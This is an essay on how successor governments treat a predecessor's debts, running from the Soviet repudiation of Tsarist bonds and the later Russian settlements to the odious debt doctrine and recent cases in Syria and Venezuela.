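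The Soviet Union could still get credit after defaulting, whereas a defaulter in Eaton and Gersovitz's model loses access to every lender. It could do so because Germany had little to gain by punishing it on behalf of French savers and much to gain by selling it machinery. However, most of this credit could only be used to buy a particular country's goods, which made it less useful to the government than a loan it could spend as it liked.

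When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it owed about $100 billion. The Moscow Times' *Loan Haggling* reports that about $35 billion of this was owed to commercial banks and firms and about $40 billion to Western governments. Lenders had evidently been willing to judge the Soviet Union by how it treated its own debts, and the law professor Odette Lienau uses the Soviet case to argue that repudiation need not ruin a state's credit. But lenders may have cared more about Soviet oil and gold than about reputation.

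The Soviet Union did let some holders of Tsarist debt recover small sums. When the United States recognized it in 1933, Moscow gave the US government its claims to old Russian assets in the United States. According to Kancelaria Skarbiec, the US government collected about $9 million on those claims and divided it among claimants in 1959. These included holders of dollar bonds that Russia had sold in 1916, who later said they had received about 4 percent of the bonds' value.

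Britain reached a settlement with the Soviet Union in July 1986. It released Tsarist assets that British banks had held since 1917 and used them to pay its bondholders a small fraction of face value. Each government agreed not to pursue further claims against the other. The law firm cites a study by Denza and Poulsen, who found in the negotiating record that the Soviet side insisted it was acting ex gratia, as a favor rather than a legal duty, and denied that successor states automatically inherit debts.

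In exchange, the Soviet Union gained access to London's capital market. This fits the wish for cheaper loans, but the settlement was probably not the kind of signal Cole and colleagues describe. The Soviet Union gave up old assets that it had been unable to use for almost seventy years, and an unstable government would have done so just as readily. The simpler explanation is that the unpaid claims of British bondholders blocked new borrowing, and the settlement removed that obstacle.

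### Six years of promises to France

French holders had to wait longer. *France closes golden deal on Tsarist bonds* (Dejevsky, 1996) reports that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, promised President François Mitterrand in 1990 that he would reimburse them. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of the Russian Federation, repeated the promise in a friendship treaty with France in 1992. By late 1996 the bondholders had received nothing.

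That autumn Russia prepared to sell its first international bond since before the revolution, and the bondholders used the sale to press their claims. Rodgers (1996), in *French step up campaign over tsarist bonds*, reports that Alexander Livshits, Russia's deputy prime minister and finance minister, arrived in London to promote the new bond and found the bondholders' advertisements in the *Financial Times*. In them, the bondholders warned that Russia's failure to keep its 1992 promise raised questions about its "ability to fulfill its obligations". They had also complained to the credit-rating agencies. Livshits's aides replied that the bondholders should take the matter up with the French government, because Russia had claims against France.

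The two governments signed a memorandum eleven days later. The main steps were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 1996 | Western governments reschedule Russia's inherited Soviet debt |
| Late October 1996 | Livshits predicts a "symbolic gesture" on the Tsarist bonds |
| November 15 | Livshits promotes the new bond in London, and French bondholders advertise against it |
| Week of November 18 | Russia sells the new bond |
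| November 26 | France and Russia sign a memorandum settling their old claims |
| May 27, 1997 | France and Russia sign the final agreement |

Russia agreed to pay $400 million over four years. France gave up its claims on the Tsarist debt, and both governments dropped all financial claims against each other from before May 9, 1945. The Moscow Times' *France Moves to Settle Tsarist Debts* reports that Russia gave up its claims to compensation for France's intervention in the civil war, a grievance it had also raised at Genoa, and to two stocks of gold. The Bolsheviks had sent one stock to Germany under their 1918 peace treaty, and France obtained it after Germany's defeat. Opponents of the Bolsheviks had seized the other during the civil war and sent it to France.

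Russia paid $400 million, about 1.3 percent of the roughly $30 billion that bondholders had claimed, including interest since 1917. But nobody had agreed on the $30 billion figure, and the French government later described the payment as the balance left after setting each country's claims against the other's. If the gold was worth a great deal, Russia gave up more than the cash payment suggests.

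Chernomyrdin, the Russian prime minister, told reporters in Paris that his government would pay its own debts and all those of its predecessors. "It is a matter of honour," he said. But under Article 7 of the final agreement, neither side's payments counted as an admission of liability or as confirmation that the claims had been valid. Adenauer, by contrast, had accepted liability before anyone had agreed on a sum.

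### What Moscow gained

Russia needed French goodwill to collect debts owed to it. The Soviet Union had lent large sums to poorer countries, and Russia had inherited these loans along with the Soviet debts. Creditor governments usually negotiate with troubled debtors through the Paris Club, an informal group in which France was a leading member. Russia had dealt with the club only as a debtor and wanted to join as a creditor. The club works by consensus, so France could probably have kept Russia out.

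In November 1996, the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia, France Agree on Tsarist Debt Settlement* described the Tsarist debt as the last obstacle to membership. Alain Juppé, the French prime minister, said that month that he wanted Russia to join, and Russia later did.

Membership could easily have been worth the $400 million. Estimates of what other countries owed Russia varied widely, and The Moscow Times thought $28 billion might be too high. If the true figure was only half that, Russia would have recouped its money by recovering an extra 3 percent of what it was owed. Even a government that never intended to borrow again would have had reason to settle on those terms.

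The settlement also allowed Russia to issue bonds in France. A week earlier, the bondholders' associations had prevented trading in Russia's new bond there, and they might have obstructed every later issue. But they had not stopped the sale. Livshits had gone to London hoping to borrow up to $500 million, and Russia sold $1 billion of bonds, which RFE/RL reported had sold out quickly on international markets.

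Lenders charged a high rate of interest. Livshits had said beforehand that the cost of borrowing was "a very important factor", and he rejected suggestions that it would be as high as 11 percent. The bondholders' campaign may have raised the rate a little, but investors had more pressing worries. The International Monetary Fund was holding back part of a $10 billion loan because of doubts about the Russian economy, and Russia had recently frozen interest payments on $24 billion of its domestic bonds. During the same visit to London, Livshits promised to resume those payments, a promise that probably mattered more to buyers than a dispute over loans from before 1917.

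Since the sale came before the memorandum, Russia did not need a settlement to return to the market, though buyers may have expected one because Livshits had been predicting a deal since October. The rescheduling of Soviet debt that spring better explains Russia's return. The Moscow Times wrote at the time that Russia had paid the $11 billion it had borrowed since 1991 on time and in full, but that unsettled Soviet debts had kept it from getting a credit rating. The rescheduling removed that obstacle. Lenders apparently cared much less about the Tsar's debts than about inherited debts that were large, recent and owed to powerful governments.

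### How France shared out the money

Russia paid the French government, which then had to decide who should receive the money. In February 1997 the government set up a commission under Jean-Claude Paye, a senior official, to work out how to find the claimants and value their losses. A written answer to a member of parliament, the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 3727*, shows that the money was meant for bondholders and also for French people and companies that had lost property in the revolution or when the Soviet Union annexed territory between 1939 and 1945.

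France passed a law on the payments in December 1999. The Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 25015* from 2013 reports that the French finance ministry counted 315,219 holders with about 9 million bonds. Even if the whole $400 million had gone to them, they would have received an average of about $1,270 each, or about $44 per bond.

The count also suggests that, by their own method of valuation, the bondholders probably recovered less than the 1.3 percent usually quoted. Reports in 1996 put the number of bonds still in French hands at about 4 million, so a claim of $30 billion meant about $7,500 per bond. A payment of $44 per bond is 0.6 percent of that. The comparison is rough because bonds differed in value.

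Many holders thought the payment was too small to end the matter. The French government's position is that the agreement settled the dispute only between the two states, which promised not to support their citizens' claims, and that private holders kept their claims even if they had accepted compensation. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled in 2003 that the agreement had no direct effect on private individuals, so holders cannot use it to demand more money from the French state.

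In practice this right is worth very little. The bondholders' strongest leverage in 1996 was that France might keep Russia out of the Paris Club, and France has promised not to help them again. French courts have treated issuing the loans as an act of state, which protects Russia from being sued there. A settlement between governments can therefore give a successor government everything it wants while leaving most creditors unpaid.

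### Suits over Tsarist bonds today

American law is more favorable to creditors because a 1976 law allows suits over foreign states' commercial dealings. In 1982 holders of Russia's 1916 dollar bonds sued the Soviet Union in New York, and they won by default in 1986 because the Soviets did not appear. The Soviet Union then hired lawyers, and in 1987 the judge threw out the judgments, ruling that the 1976 law did not apply to conduct that old. An appeals court agreed in 1988. The Supreme Court undermined that reasoning in 2004, when it held in a case against Austria that the law covers conduct from before 1976.

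In June 2025 an American company, Noble Capital RSD, filed a new lawsuit in Washington over the same 1916 bond issue. Russia had sold $25 million of the bonds, which paid 5.5 percent and fell due in 1921. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Investment Fund Sues Russia Over $225Bln in Unpaid Tsarist-Era Debts* (2026) reports that Noble claimed to own $25 million of them, sought more than $225 billion, and hoped to collect from Russian state assets that the United States froze after the invasion of Ukraine.

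The size of the claim depends almost entirely on the method of calculation. With simple interest since the last payment in 1918, $25 million grows to about $170 million. The bonds also promised payment at the gold value of 1916. Gold was worth about 160 times as much in dollars when Noble sued, which raises the total to about $27 billion. Compounding the interest every year would raise that total to more than $1 trillion. Kancelaria Skarbiec could not reconstruct Noble's figure from the complaint.

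Russia's lawyers say the whole case rests on a single $1,000 bond, which Noble bought online for about $50. The court has not ruled on this. Even a complete victory would bring in far less than $225 billion, because only about $5 billion of the frozen assets are in the United States, and Congress has authorized the president to use those for Ukraine.

Russia's legal defense is quite different from Chernomyrdin's promise in Paris. Its lawyers argue that the Russian Federation is one of fifteen new states that emerged from the Soviet Union, and that none of them agreed to take on the empire's debts. Vladimir Kolychev, a deputy finance minister, has also denied that Russia has any duty to pay them, according to Република's *Американски фонд „откри“ царски долг*. Noble points to the British and French settlements as proof that Russia accepted responsibility. Russia prepared for this argument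 when it included Article 7. If a court treated a voluntary settlement as an admission, other successors would have a reason never to settle.

In January 2026 Russia asked the court to dismiss the case. Mail.ru's *Россия потребовала оштрафовать инвестфонд за иск в США по царским бондам* reports that Russia warned in this request of possible suits against the United States over American intervention in the civil war, and that in April it asked the court to penalize Noble for bringing the case. As of September 8, 2026, the judge had not published a decision.

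A company related to Noble has already lost a similar case against China over bonds from the last imperial dynasty. It argued that China had given up its immunity by selling new bonds in 2020 and 2021. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Does China Have to Pay Qing Dynasty Bonds?* explains that the judge found no connection between the new bonds and the old ones and dismissed the suit in September 2025. The company has appealed. If the ruling stands, a government can return to the bond market without giving holders of repudiated debt a new way to sue it.

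### The default of August 1998

In August 1998, less than two years after the Paris memorandum, Russia defaulted on its ruble bonds, which had financed much of its budget deficit. The bonds lost about 90 percent of their value. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Paris Club Debt and U.S. Interests* cites an estimate that paying all of Russia's foreign debts on schedule would have taken more than 80 percent of the federal tax revenue planned for 1999.

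Short of money in 1998, Russia kept paying the foreign debts it had contracted itself but stopped fully paying those it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Investors who had bought Russia's own foreign bonds therefore fared much better than those who had trusted Chernomyrdin's promise to pay his predecessors' debts. The Bolsheviks had also put their own debts ahead of inherited ones, but they did so on principle.

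The inherited debts became easier to pay as the economy recovered, but Russia still tried to pay less. In January 2001 its prime minister, Mikhail Kasyanov, announced that it would pay only $1.6 billion of the $3.6 billion of Soviet debt due to Paris Club governments that year. The International Monetary Fund indicated that it would not approve a new program unless Russia paid. Germany made full membership of the G-8, the group of leading industrial powers, conditional on payment, and a rating agency ruled out an upgrade. President Vladimir Putin then promised to pay in full. Tsarist bondholders had held comparable leverage only in 1996, when Russia wanted to join the Paris Club.

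A patient government could also have run out of money in 1998, so the default does not prove that Russia's leaders were short-sighted in 1996. In the signalling model, a settlement does not protect a government from bad luck. The more basic problem with the settlement as a signal is that Russia paid too little for lenders to learn much from it. Russia promised France $400 million over four years, a week after receiving $1 billion from a single bond sale. Its foreign debt grew by about $50 billion between 1991 and 1998, so the settlement cost less than 1 percent of the increase. Even a government that planned to default within two years would have found that price worth paying, especially since the settlement came with a seat in the Paris Club.

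## Other successors, and the argument for refusing

The Bolsheviks refused the Tsar's debts on principle, and Russia later paid France a token sum when it wanted to join the Paris Club. Other new governments accepted a hated predecessor's debts almost at once, or refused them and later had to go back to the lenders. Several had a stronger moral case for refusing than the Bolsheviks, but most of them negotiated or paid anyway.

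### Two restored kings

When Napoleon fell in April 1814, he left about 759 million francs of unpaid bills, more than the French government collected in a normal year. Many of the creditors were French army suppliers. Louis XVIII, the Bourbon king who replaced him, had spent more than twenty years in exile, and many of his followers saw no reason to pay for a usurper's wars. His finance minister, Baron Louis, insisted on paying in full. The king's new constitution declared every commitment the state had made to its creditors inviolable.

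A law of September 1814 let a creditor owed 1,000 francs choose between rentes (perpetual government bonds) with that face value, which paid 50 francs a year, and a three-year Treasury bond paying 8 percent. At 65 percent of face value, roughly their price that summer, the rentes were worth 650 francs and yielded about 7.7 percent. At that yield, the Treasury bond was worth slightly more than 1,000 francs, so a creditor who chose it lost nothing.

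Napoleon returned in March 1815 and lost another war, and the victors charged France an indemnity of 700 million francs. The royalists who won that year's elections wanted to pay the old creditors only in rentes at face value, which would have cost the creditors about 40 percent. A compromise in April 1816 gave them certificates that paid 5 percent interest and fell due from 1821. They waited longer and earned less interest than Baron Louis had promised, but they kept their principal.

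France could soon borrow abroad. From 1817 the bankers Baring of London and Hope of Amsterdam bought large amounts of rentes, at first for little more than half their face value. France used the money to pay the indemnity, and the occupying armies left in 1818, two years early. The victors had reason to welcome these loans because they wanted their indemnity, so it is hard to say how much the treatment of Napoleon's suppliers helped France borrow. But the suppliers had no foreign army behind them, and parliament came close to paying them much less, which makes France one of the clearer cases of a successor that paid a predecessor's debts when it could have refused.

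Ferdinand VII of Spain, by contrast, refused to honor earlier debts. Liberal officers forced him to accept a constitution in 1820, and the Cortes, the Spanish parliament, then borrowed heavily in London and Paris. In 1823 a French army restored his absolute power, and he declared void everything the constitutional government had done, including its loans. He had been king the whole time, so he had to argue that he had acted under duress.

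Holders of the Cortes bonds received almost nothing for a decade. Ferdinand's refusal to honor the debt made borrowing more expensive without ending it. He remained largely unable to borrow in London, but in Paris the banker Alejandro Aguado went on selling Spanish bonds at heavy discounts.

Ferdinand died in 1833, and his widow ruled for their infant daughter while fighting a civil war against his brother. She needed money and the support of the liberals, whose side had taken out the loans. In 1834 her government recognized the Cortes bonds and exchanged them for new ones that paid interest on two-thirds of the principal and initially none on the rest. It also raised a new foreign loan, but by the end of 1836 it had stopped paying interest again. In the signalling model, an impatient government behaves this way if the settlement is cheap enough, although the war might have emptied the treasury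 under any ruler.

### China pays Britain but not America

The People's Republic of China, founded in 1949, refused to repay foreign bonds issued by the emperors and the republic that followed them. When American holders of a 1911 railway bond sued, the Chinese government replied in 1983 that under international law successors do not inherit odious debts. In 1987 it settled with Britain, paying a lump sum of a few tens of millions of dollars for the old bonds and for British property it had seized itself, and the two governments dropped their claims against each other.

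That was a small fraction of what the British claimants believed they were owed. In return, China could sell bonds in London, where the unpaid claims had stood in its way. The Soviet Union had made a similar bargain a year earlier. Nobody could have forced China to pay, and it had already refused for 38 years. It never settled with the American bondholders, yet in 1994 it sold $1 billion of new bonds to investors in the United States and elsewhere. China apparently paid only the creditors who could obstruct its borrowing.

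### When is a debt odious?

Beijing was using an argument that American diplomats had made in 1898. After the United States took Cuba from Spain, the diplomats refused to accept the debts that Spain had charged to the island. They argued that Spain had borrowed much of the money to put down Cuban revolts and that the lenders had known the risk.

Taft's 1923 ruling on Costa Rica became another precedent. The disputed sum was 998,000 colones, which the Royal Bank of Canada had received in notes for a check drawn by Tinoco's government, according to the arbitration convention held by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (1923). Taft treated Tinoco's regime as a real government, even though Britain and the United States had never recognized it, and did not use Tinoco's usurpation as a ground for rejecting the bank's claim.

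The bank lost because of what it knew and when it paid. A summary reprinted in Probe International's *Odious Debts* (1988) says the transactions were "full of irregularities" and took place as the movement to overthrow Tinoco was gaining strength. *Response by Professor Weisburd* (2008) quotes Taft's requirement that the bank prove "actual furnishing of money to the government for its legitimate use," and points out that Taft did not state which law imposed this duty. The ruling is therefore a narrow basis for a general right to refuse a dictator's debts, and a bank that had lent for roads or salaries might well have won.

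Alexander Sack, a Russian jurist in exile, coined the term "odious debt" in 1927. New Books Network's *Odette Lienau, Rethinking Sovereign Debt* summarizes his doctrine as holding that a new government need not take over a debt that its predecessor contracted without the people's consent and not for their benefit. Buchheit and Gulati (2011), in *Responsible Sovereign Lending and Borrowing*, add the condition that the lender knew where the money was going, which greatly limited the doctrine's reach. To keep new governments from judging their own cases, Sack proposed that they prove the purpose of the loan and the lender's knowledge before an international tribunal. The lender could then try to show that some of the money had served the country.

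Buchheit and Gulati list questions that critics consider unanswerable, such as what makes a regime despotic, whether a debt can be partly odious, and who decides. Suppose a dictator borrows $100 million and spends $60 million on a port and $40 million on his secret police. The port still serves the country, so perhaps the successor should pay for that part. But if he would have built the port from taxes anyway, the loan in effect paid only for the police, and tracing the money would not reveal this.

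### The price of a right to refuse

Even a fair tribunal could make loans more expensive for governments that deserve them. Opinio Juris' *Commentary on “Who is the Sovereign in Sovereign Debt?” by Odette Lienau* (2008) warns that canceling a despot's debts could damage credit markets and limit the country's later access to capital. Lenders would also charge more to any government whose legitimacy a successor might dispute.

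Suppose a reforming government has a 20 percent chance of falling within a year, and safe loans earn 5 percent. If every successor repaid, lenders who care only about the average loss would charge the government 5 percent too. If half of all successors could get the loan canceled, lenders would have a 10 percent chance of losing everything. They would need to charge about 16.7 percent, because a 90 percent chance of receiving $116.70 is worth roughly the $105 that a safe $100 loan returns. Even honest reformers would pay this rate, since a general who overthrew them could call their loans odious. Supporters of the doctrine want real despots to face the higher rate.

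The economists Seema Jayachandran and Michael Kremer proposed a way around this in *Odious Debt* (2006). An international body, perhaps the UN Security Council, would declare a regime odious. Successors could refuse to repay anything lent to the regime after the declaration, but earlier loans would stay valid. Lenders would know which loans were at risk, so they would stop lending to the odious regime and lend to other governments at the ordinary rate. Jayachandran and Kremer thought this would work better than trade sanctions, because traders can profit from evading those, while a bank that broke a loan sanction would risk not being repaid.

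The timing also makes the body easier to trust. Once a bank has lent to a poor country, a sympathetic tribunal may be tempted to call even an honest loan odious, because canceling it moves money from the bank to poor people. Banks would foresee this and charge every poor country higher interest. A body that can rule only on future loans doesn't face this temptation, because listing an honest government as odious would hurt its people by cutting off their credit.

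A public declaration would also help a successor's reputation. In Cole and Kehoe's model, refusing to pay can make a government look dishonest to everyone who deals with it. If everyone already knows that certain loans do not bind successors, refusing to repay them reveals little about a government's character. Jayachandran and Kremer suggested supporting this expectation with laws that bar creditors from seizing a successor's assets to collect on such loans.

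The proposal would not have helped governments that already had a dictator's debts, because it does not apply to past loans. It also depends on politics. Russia could have vetoed any attempt in the Security Council to list Bashar al-Assad's government while Russia was supporting him in Syria's civil war. Lenders might even take a regime's absence from the list as assurance that its successor would have to pay.

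### Nicaragua, South Africa and Iraq

In July 1979 the Sandinistas, a left-wing guerrilla movement, overthrew Anastasio Somoza, whose family had dominated Nicaragua for more than forty years. They inherited about $1.6 billion of foreign debt and only about $3.5 million in reserves. At first they spoke of refusing loans that had bought Somoza's weapons or enriched his circle, but they soon recognized the debt, saying they needed foreign credit to rebuild the country. Even Fidel Castro reportedly advised them not to break with Western banks.

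In December 1980 the Sandinistas agreed with commercial banks to reschedule about $580 million of debt. The banks gave up no principal but spread repayment over twelve years, and for the first few years Nicaragua had to pay only 7 percent interest in cash. Market rates were then well above 10 percent. On a $100 loan at 15 percent, Nicaragua would pay $7 in the first year and add the other $8 of interest to its debt, so the agreement saved cash without reducing what it owed.

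Governments and international institutions lent to the Sandinistas, but the banks provided little new money. Nicaragua stopped paying the banks within a few years, as war and American hostility wrecked its economy. In 1995 it bought back most of its commercial debt at 8 cents on the dollar. The Sandinistas were free to refuse to pay in 1979, but Bulow and Rogoff's defaulter saves instead of borrowing, and the Sandinistas were in no position to do that with an empty treasury.

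South Africa's first democratic government, elected in 1994, took over the debts of the white-minority regime that had imprisoned many of its leaders. It asked for no reduction and kept to the repayment schedule its predecessor had negotiated with foreign banks in 1993. In December 1994 it sold $750 million of bonds abroad. When church leaders and other campaigners later called for it to refuse the apartheid debt, ministers answered that repudiation would frighten investors and make borrowing more expensive.

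The wish for foreign credit explains only part of this. The government owed more than nine-tenths of its debt in rand, much of it to pension funds for public employees, so a broad repudiation would have hurt South African savers and the civil servants whose cooperation the new leaders needed. The African National Congress had also won power through negotiation rather than conquest. It could legally have passed a law repudiating the debts, but that would have endangered the settlement that brought it to office. Yet where South Africa was the creditor, Nelson Mandela's government wrote off debts that Namibia had inherited from the years of South African rule.

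Iraq had the strongest case of the three and the most powerful supporter. After American forces removed Saddam Hussein in 2003, the US Treasury secretary, John Snow, said that Iraqis should not have to bear the dictator's debts, which Buchheit and Gulati put at roughly $130 billion. But Iraq did not ask any tribunal to declare the debts odious. It negotiated with its lenders and presented the talks as a way back to normal relations with them. Its advisers, who included Buchheit's law firm, expected more from a general reduction than from arguing over thousands of separate loans.

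In November 2004 the Paris Club governments agreed to cancel 80 percent of Iraq's debt to them in stages, most of which were tied to International Monetary Fund programs. The United States had asked for about 95 percent, and France had offered about 50. Commercial creditors did worse, recovering only about 10 cents on the dollar, according to El Financiero's *Bonos de Venezuela ‘salen del purgatorio’* (2026).

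Fear of lawsuits does not explain why Iraq paid even this much. Buchheit and Gulati note that the time limit for suing had passed on most of the claims, yet Iraq settled them along with the rest. The Security Council had also protected Iraq's oil revenue from seizure. But Iraq depended on American troops and on help from the governments that held much of its debt, so it was not free to ignore those creditors. It did not sell a bond abroad on its own credit until 2017, thirteen years after the Paris Club agreement.

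Iraq paid another of Saddam's bills in full when the Security Council made it compensate victims of his 1990 invasion of Kuwait. The United Nations took the money directly from Iraq's oil income, and the last payment, in 2022, brought the total to $52.4 billion. Nobody thought Iraqis had consented to the invasion or benefited from it, but the UN, unlike the banks that had lent to Saddam, had a way to collect.

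The amount of debt relief in these cases did not match the strength of the moral argument. Nicaragua and South Africa accepted their debts with no reduction in principal. Iraq's creditors gave up most of their claims, largely because the United States wanted them to. The doctrine of odious debt may have helped Iraq in the negotiations, but its effect is hard to separate from that of American pressure.

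An independent expert's report to the United Nations argues that states repay to protect their credit, and that this practical choice is not evidence of an absolute legal duty. If so, a successor with good credit and no need to pay would be free to stop.

### Do lenders punish every refusal?

Odette Lienau thinks governments such as these overestimated how uniformly lenders must react. In *Rethinking Sovereign Debt* (2014), she argues that the rule of repaying after every change of regime is a product of particular political circumstances, not a law of markets. She summarized the book that year in an article, *It's time we reconsidered the principle that states must always repay* (Lienau, 2014).

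She rejects three common assumptions. Lenders' judgments are not politically neutral, because someone who thinks a debt belongs to a ruler will read a refusal to pay differently from someone who thinks it belongs to the state. These judgments also change from one period to another. And creditors can react differently from one another, since a bank that holds the repudiated bonds has a grievance that a rival bank does not.

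Lienau attributes the strict rule of later decades to changes in who was lending. After the Second World War, public lenders such as the World Bank insisted on repayment because their own operations depended on it. When private banks returned to lending in the 1970s, they lent in syndicates, groups that share one loan, which left less room for an outsider to make a separate offer. In the debt crises of the 1980s, the banks coordinated with the International Monetary Fund and the US Treasury. Lienau thinks this is why revolutionary governments in Nicaragua, Iran, the Philippines and South Africa all acknowledged inherited debts.

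The Soviet case supports part of Lienau's argument. She read letters between banks and governments and found that newer American banks, which wanted to win customers from established European lenders, were interested in doing business with the Soviets. Economists had concluded from the lack of Soviet bond sales that nobody would lend to a government that had repudiated the Tsar's debts, but the US government's political objections help explain why the American banks lent so little.

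But the banks' willingness to lend does not mean that they completed any loans. They may also have disapproved of the repudiation and cared only how the Soviets treated debts they had taken on themselves. The Soviet case shows that lenders can overlook a refusal, but it is weaker evidence that they excused it because of the principle behind it.

Costa Rica borrowed more easily, selling about $8 million of bonds in New York in 1926, three years after Taft's ruling and six years after it canceled Tinoco's transactions. Lienau takes this as evidence that creditors can reasonably lend after a repudiation. But Costa Rica had refused very little. The Royal Bank's 998,000 colones came to about $250,000, or 3 percent of the new loan, at the rate of 4 colones to the dollar that Costa Rica adopted soon after the arbitration. Costa Rica had also agreed to arbitration and won, so lenders could see it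 as a government that followed the rules. American investors were lending freely throughout Latin America in those years anyway.

Ferdinand's Spain fits Lienau's point about creditors better than either of her own cases. He refused to repay the Cortes loans on royalist principle, and bankers in Paris kept lending to him at a high price, while London mostly would not. Lienau has shown that a refusal need not close every market, but not that lenders treat a well-justified refusal as no default at all.

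LSE's *Book Review* (2014) calls the book convincing but raises the question of how power and alliances affect which countries can make exceptions for themselves. The settlement with Iraq suggests they matter a great deal. Two governments that inherited large defaults have faced the same issue since 2025, and foreign powers strongly influence both.

### Syria sorts its creditors

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and he fled to Russia. The new government in Damascus has neither accepted nor rejected his debts as a whole:

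| Creditor | Unpaid debt | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank | $15.5 million | Saudi Arabia and Qatar paid it in May 2025 |
| Other lenders that Damascus recognizes | $4.8–4.9 billion | Damascus is negotiating easier terms |
| Iran | Almost $17 billion | Damascus refuses to pay |
| Russia | About $1.2 billion | Damascus refuses to pay |

The figures for Iran and Russia come from the Syrian central bank through the World Bank, and nobody has checked them with the creditors. ČT24's *Sýrie nesplatí dluhy vůči Íránu a Rusku, řekl tamní ministr financí* reports that Iranian members of parliament have spoken of $20–30 billion. AzerNEWS's *Syria excludes Assad-era debts to Moscow and Tehran from official liabilities* cites estimates of up to $50 billion. UA.News' *Syria refuses to pay Russia and Iran billions of dollars in debt* also gives a much lower World Bank figure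 for Russia of $525 million.

Paying Syria's arrears to the World Bank brought a quick return. The payment made Syria eligible for millions of dollars in grants, according to Reuters' *World Bank says Syria eligible for new loans as arrears cleared* (2025). In June 2025 the bank approved an emergency electricity project, its first in Syria in almost four decades (World Bank, 2025). Two friendly governments paid the whole sum for Syria's new government.

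Mohammed Yisr Barnieh, Syria's finance minister, rejected the Iranian and Russian claims in parliament on December 2, 2026. Berliner Zeitung's *Keinen Dollar für Moskau und Teheran* (2026) reports that he called them odious debt and said he could not pay Tehran or Moscow a single dollar or Syrian pound. According to UA.News, his reason was that Assad had borrowed to stay in power rather than to meet the country's needs. Barnieh also threatened to answer a claim for $10 billion with a counterclaim for $100 billion, though Damascus has published no calculation of its losses.

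Barnieh has a strong case on two of Sack's conditions. Syrians had no say in the loans, and the lenders knew what Assad was doing because they were fighting on his side. It is less clear that the people received no benefit. Iran's credit lines paid for oil and other imports during the war, and some of these must have reached ordinary Syrians.

Barnieh's decision to recognize the remaining debt is harder to explain with the doctrine. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, reports that this debt consists mostly of loans from before the civil war began in 2011. Assad and his father ruled without free elections in those years too, so the people had not consented to these loans either. The loans did pay for infrastructure and social projects, which gives Damascus a principled reason to treat them differently. But self-interest could also explain the decision, since the recognized debt includes loans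 from the Islamic Development Bank, which can help with reconstruction, while Iran backed the side that lost.

Berliner Zeitung describes one proposal under which Syria would pay the Islamic Development Bank 20 percent of its claim and turn the rest into an interest-free loan over 15 years. If Syria repaid that loan in equal yearly installments, the offer would be worth about 75 cents on the dollar to a lender who wanted a 5 percent return. That would be an unusually good recovery from a government emerging from a long war.

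Syria's refusal will be a poor test of whether lenders accept the odious debt doctrine. Western and Gulf lenders would rather their money not go to Iran, and they may see Syria as a safer borrower if it owes $17 billion less. Syria has also kept its ties with Russia, on which it depends for food, energy and weapons parts, so Russia has other ways to press its smaller claim. Berliner Zeitung cites a specialist study that found no court, arbitral tribunal or rating agency had given the doctrine significant recognition.

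### Venezuela's bonds after Maduro

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on January 3, 2026. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, and much of the old government remained. Venezuela had been in default since 2017, when the United States imposed financial sanctions. Rodríguez can hardly claim she had no part in Maduro's government, and she blames the debt's growth on the sanctions, which she says the opposition asked for.

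On November 24 the government published its first full account of what it owes. *Venezuela stellt Umschuldungsplan in Aussicht* (George, Armas and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of $237.5 billion, or 242 percent of the country's annual output. Bonds account for $110.1 billion, including $45.9 billion of unpaid interest. Analysts warned that the total looked exaggerated (Rocha, 2026, *Venezuela outlines debt load ahead of restructuring*). A debtor about to negotiate has some reason to overstate what it owes, because a larger debt makes a small offer seem more reasonable.

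Rodríguez wants to restructure the debt, not repudiate it. UA.News' *Venezuela plans to restructure $237.54 billion in public debt* reports that she expects a settlement to let Venezuela obtain $10–17 billion from foreign governments and international institutions. She has hired a firm to audit the commercial debt and says she will not recognize obligations linked to corruption. Her approach is closer to Taft's than to the Bolsheviks', since she would examine particular transactions and still recognize the rest.

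Investors bid up Venezuela's bonds without waiting for her plans. Hindustan Times' *Venezuela’s astoundingly messy debts are about to get messier* reports that ten-year bonds rose from 33 to 43 cents on the dollar after Maduro's capture. Sanctions had kept creditors from negotiating with Maduro, so his removal made a deal possible whatever his successor thought of the debt. As with the Tsarist bonds in 1918, the price partly reflected what a foreign government might do.

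The Atlantic Council's *Inside the power struggle over Venezuela’s debt restructuring* cites research by Citi, an American bank, that suggests creditors could recover about 45 cents on the dollar. Traders usually quote defaulted bonds per dollar of principal. If Citi's figure follows that convention, bondholders would receive about $29 billion on $64 billion of principal, or only 26 cents per dollar of the full claim with interest. Either rate would be well above what Iraq's commercial creditors received.

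Venezuela has limited freedom to refuse. The Atlantic Council notes that Washington effectively controls its main sources of oil revenue, much as the Western Allies controlled West Germany's foreign relations in 1951. American investment firms hold many of the bonds, while China, which is owed roughly $20 billion, has little influence over where the oil money goes. Teleamazonas' *Venezuela buscará acuerdo para reestructurar deuda externa* (2026) reports that Rodríguez told parliament on December 1 that she would seek an amicable agreement with the creditors.

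## Studies of many countries: does settling old debts restore credit?

The governments of Syria and Venezuela both hope to raise money abroad once they have dealt with their inherited debts. One country's history can't show whether this works, because nobody can observe what lenders would have done if the government had refused to pay. Researchers have therefore compared many countries, but for decades their results conflicted. Most researchers treated a country as the same borrower regardless of who governed it, so their findings apply to new governments only if lenders hold them responsible for their predecessors' conduct.

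### Lending in the nineteenth century

The best evidence that defaulters had to settle old debts before borrowing again comes from the nineteenth century. Tomz (2007) looked at 16 governments that defaulted between 1820 and 1870 and found that only Greece borrowed while still in default. Greek revolutionaries had borrowed in London to fight for independence and stopped paying in 1826. The new monarchy raised a loan in 1833 without settling with those lenders, but Britain, France and Russia guaranteed it. Because investors were trusting those three powers, the Greek loan is weak evidence that a defaulter could borrow on its own credit without settling.

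Tomz also compared what 30 governments paid to borrow in 1872. Governments with a good record paid about 5.5 percent, while past defaulters and new borrowers paid more than 8 percent. Differences remained after he allowed for each country's debts and export earnings. On a loan of £1 million, the gap would have cost at least £25,000 a year. A successor state could not have avoided the higher rate by disowning the old debts and presenting itself as a new country, because lenders charged new borrowers about as much as defaulters.

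In his theory, lenders sort governments into those that pay even in hard times, those that pay only in good times, and those that default whenever it suits them. Lenders change their opinion of a government when it acts contrary to their expectations. A default therefore hurts a government's reputation more in a prosperous year than in a depression, and paying through a depression can improve a poor reputation.

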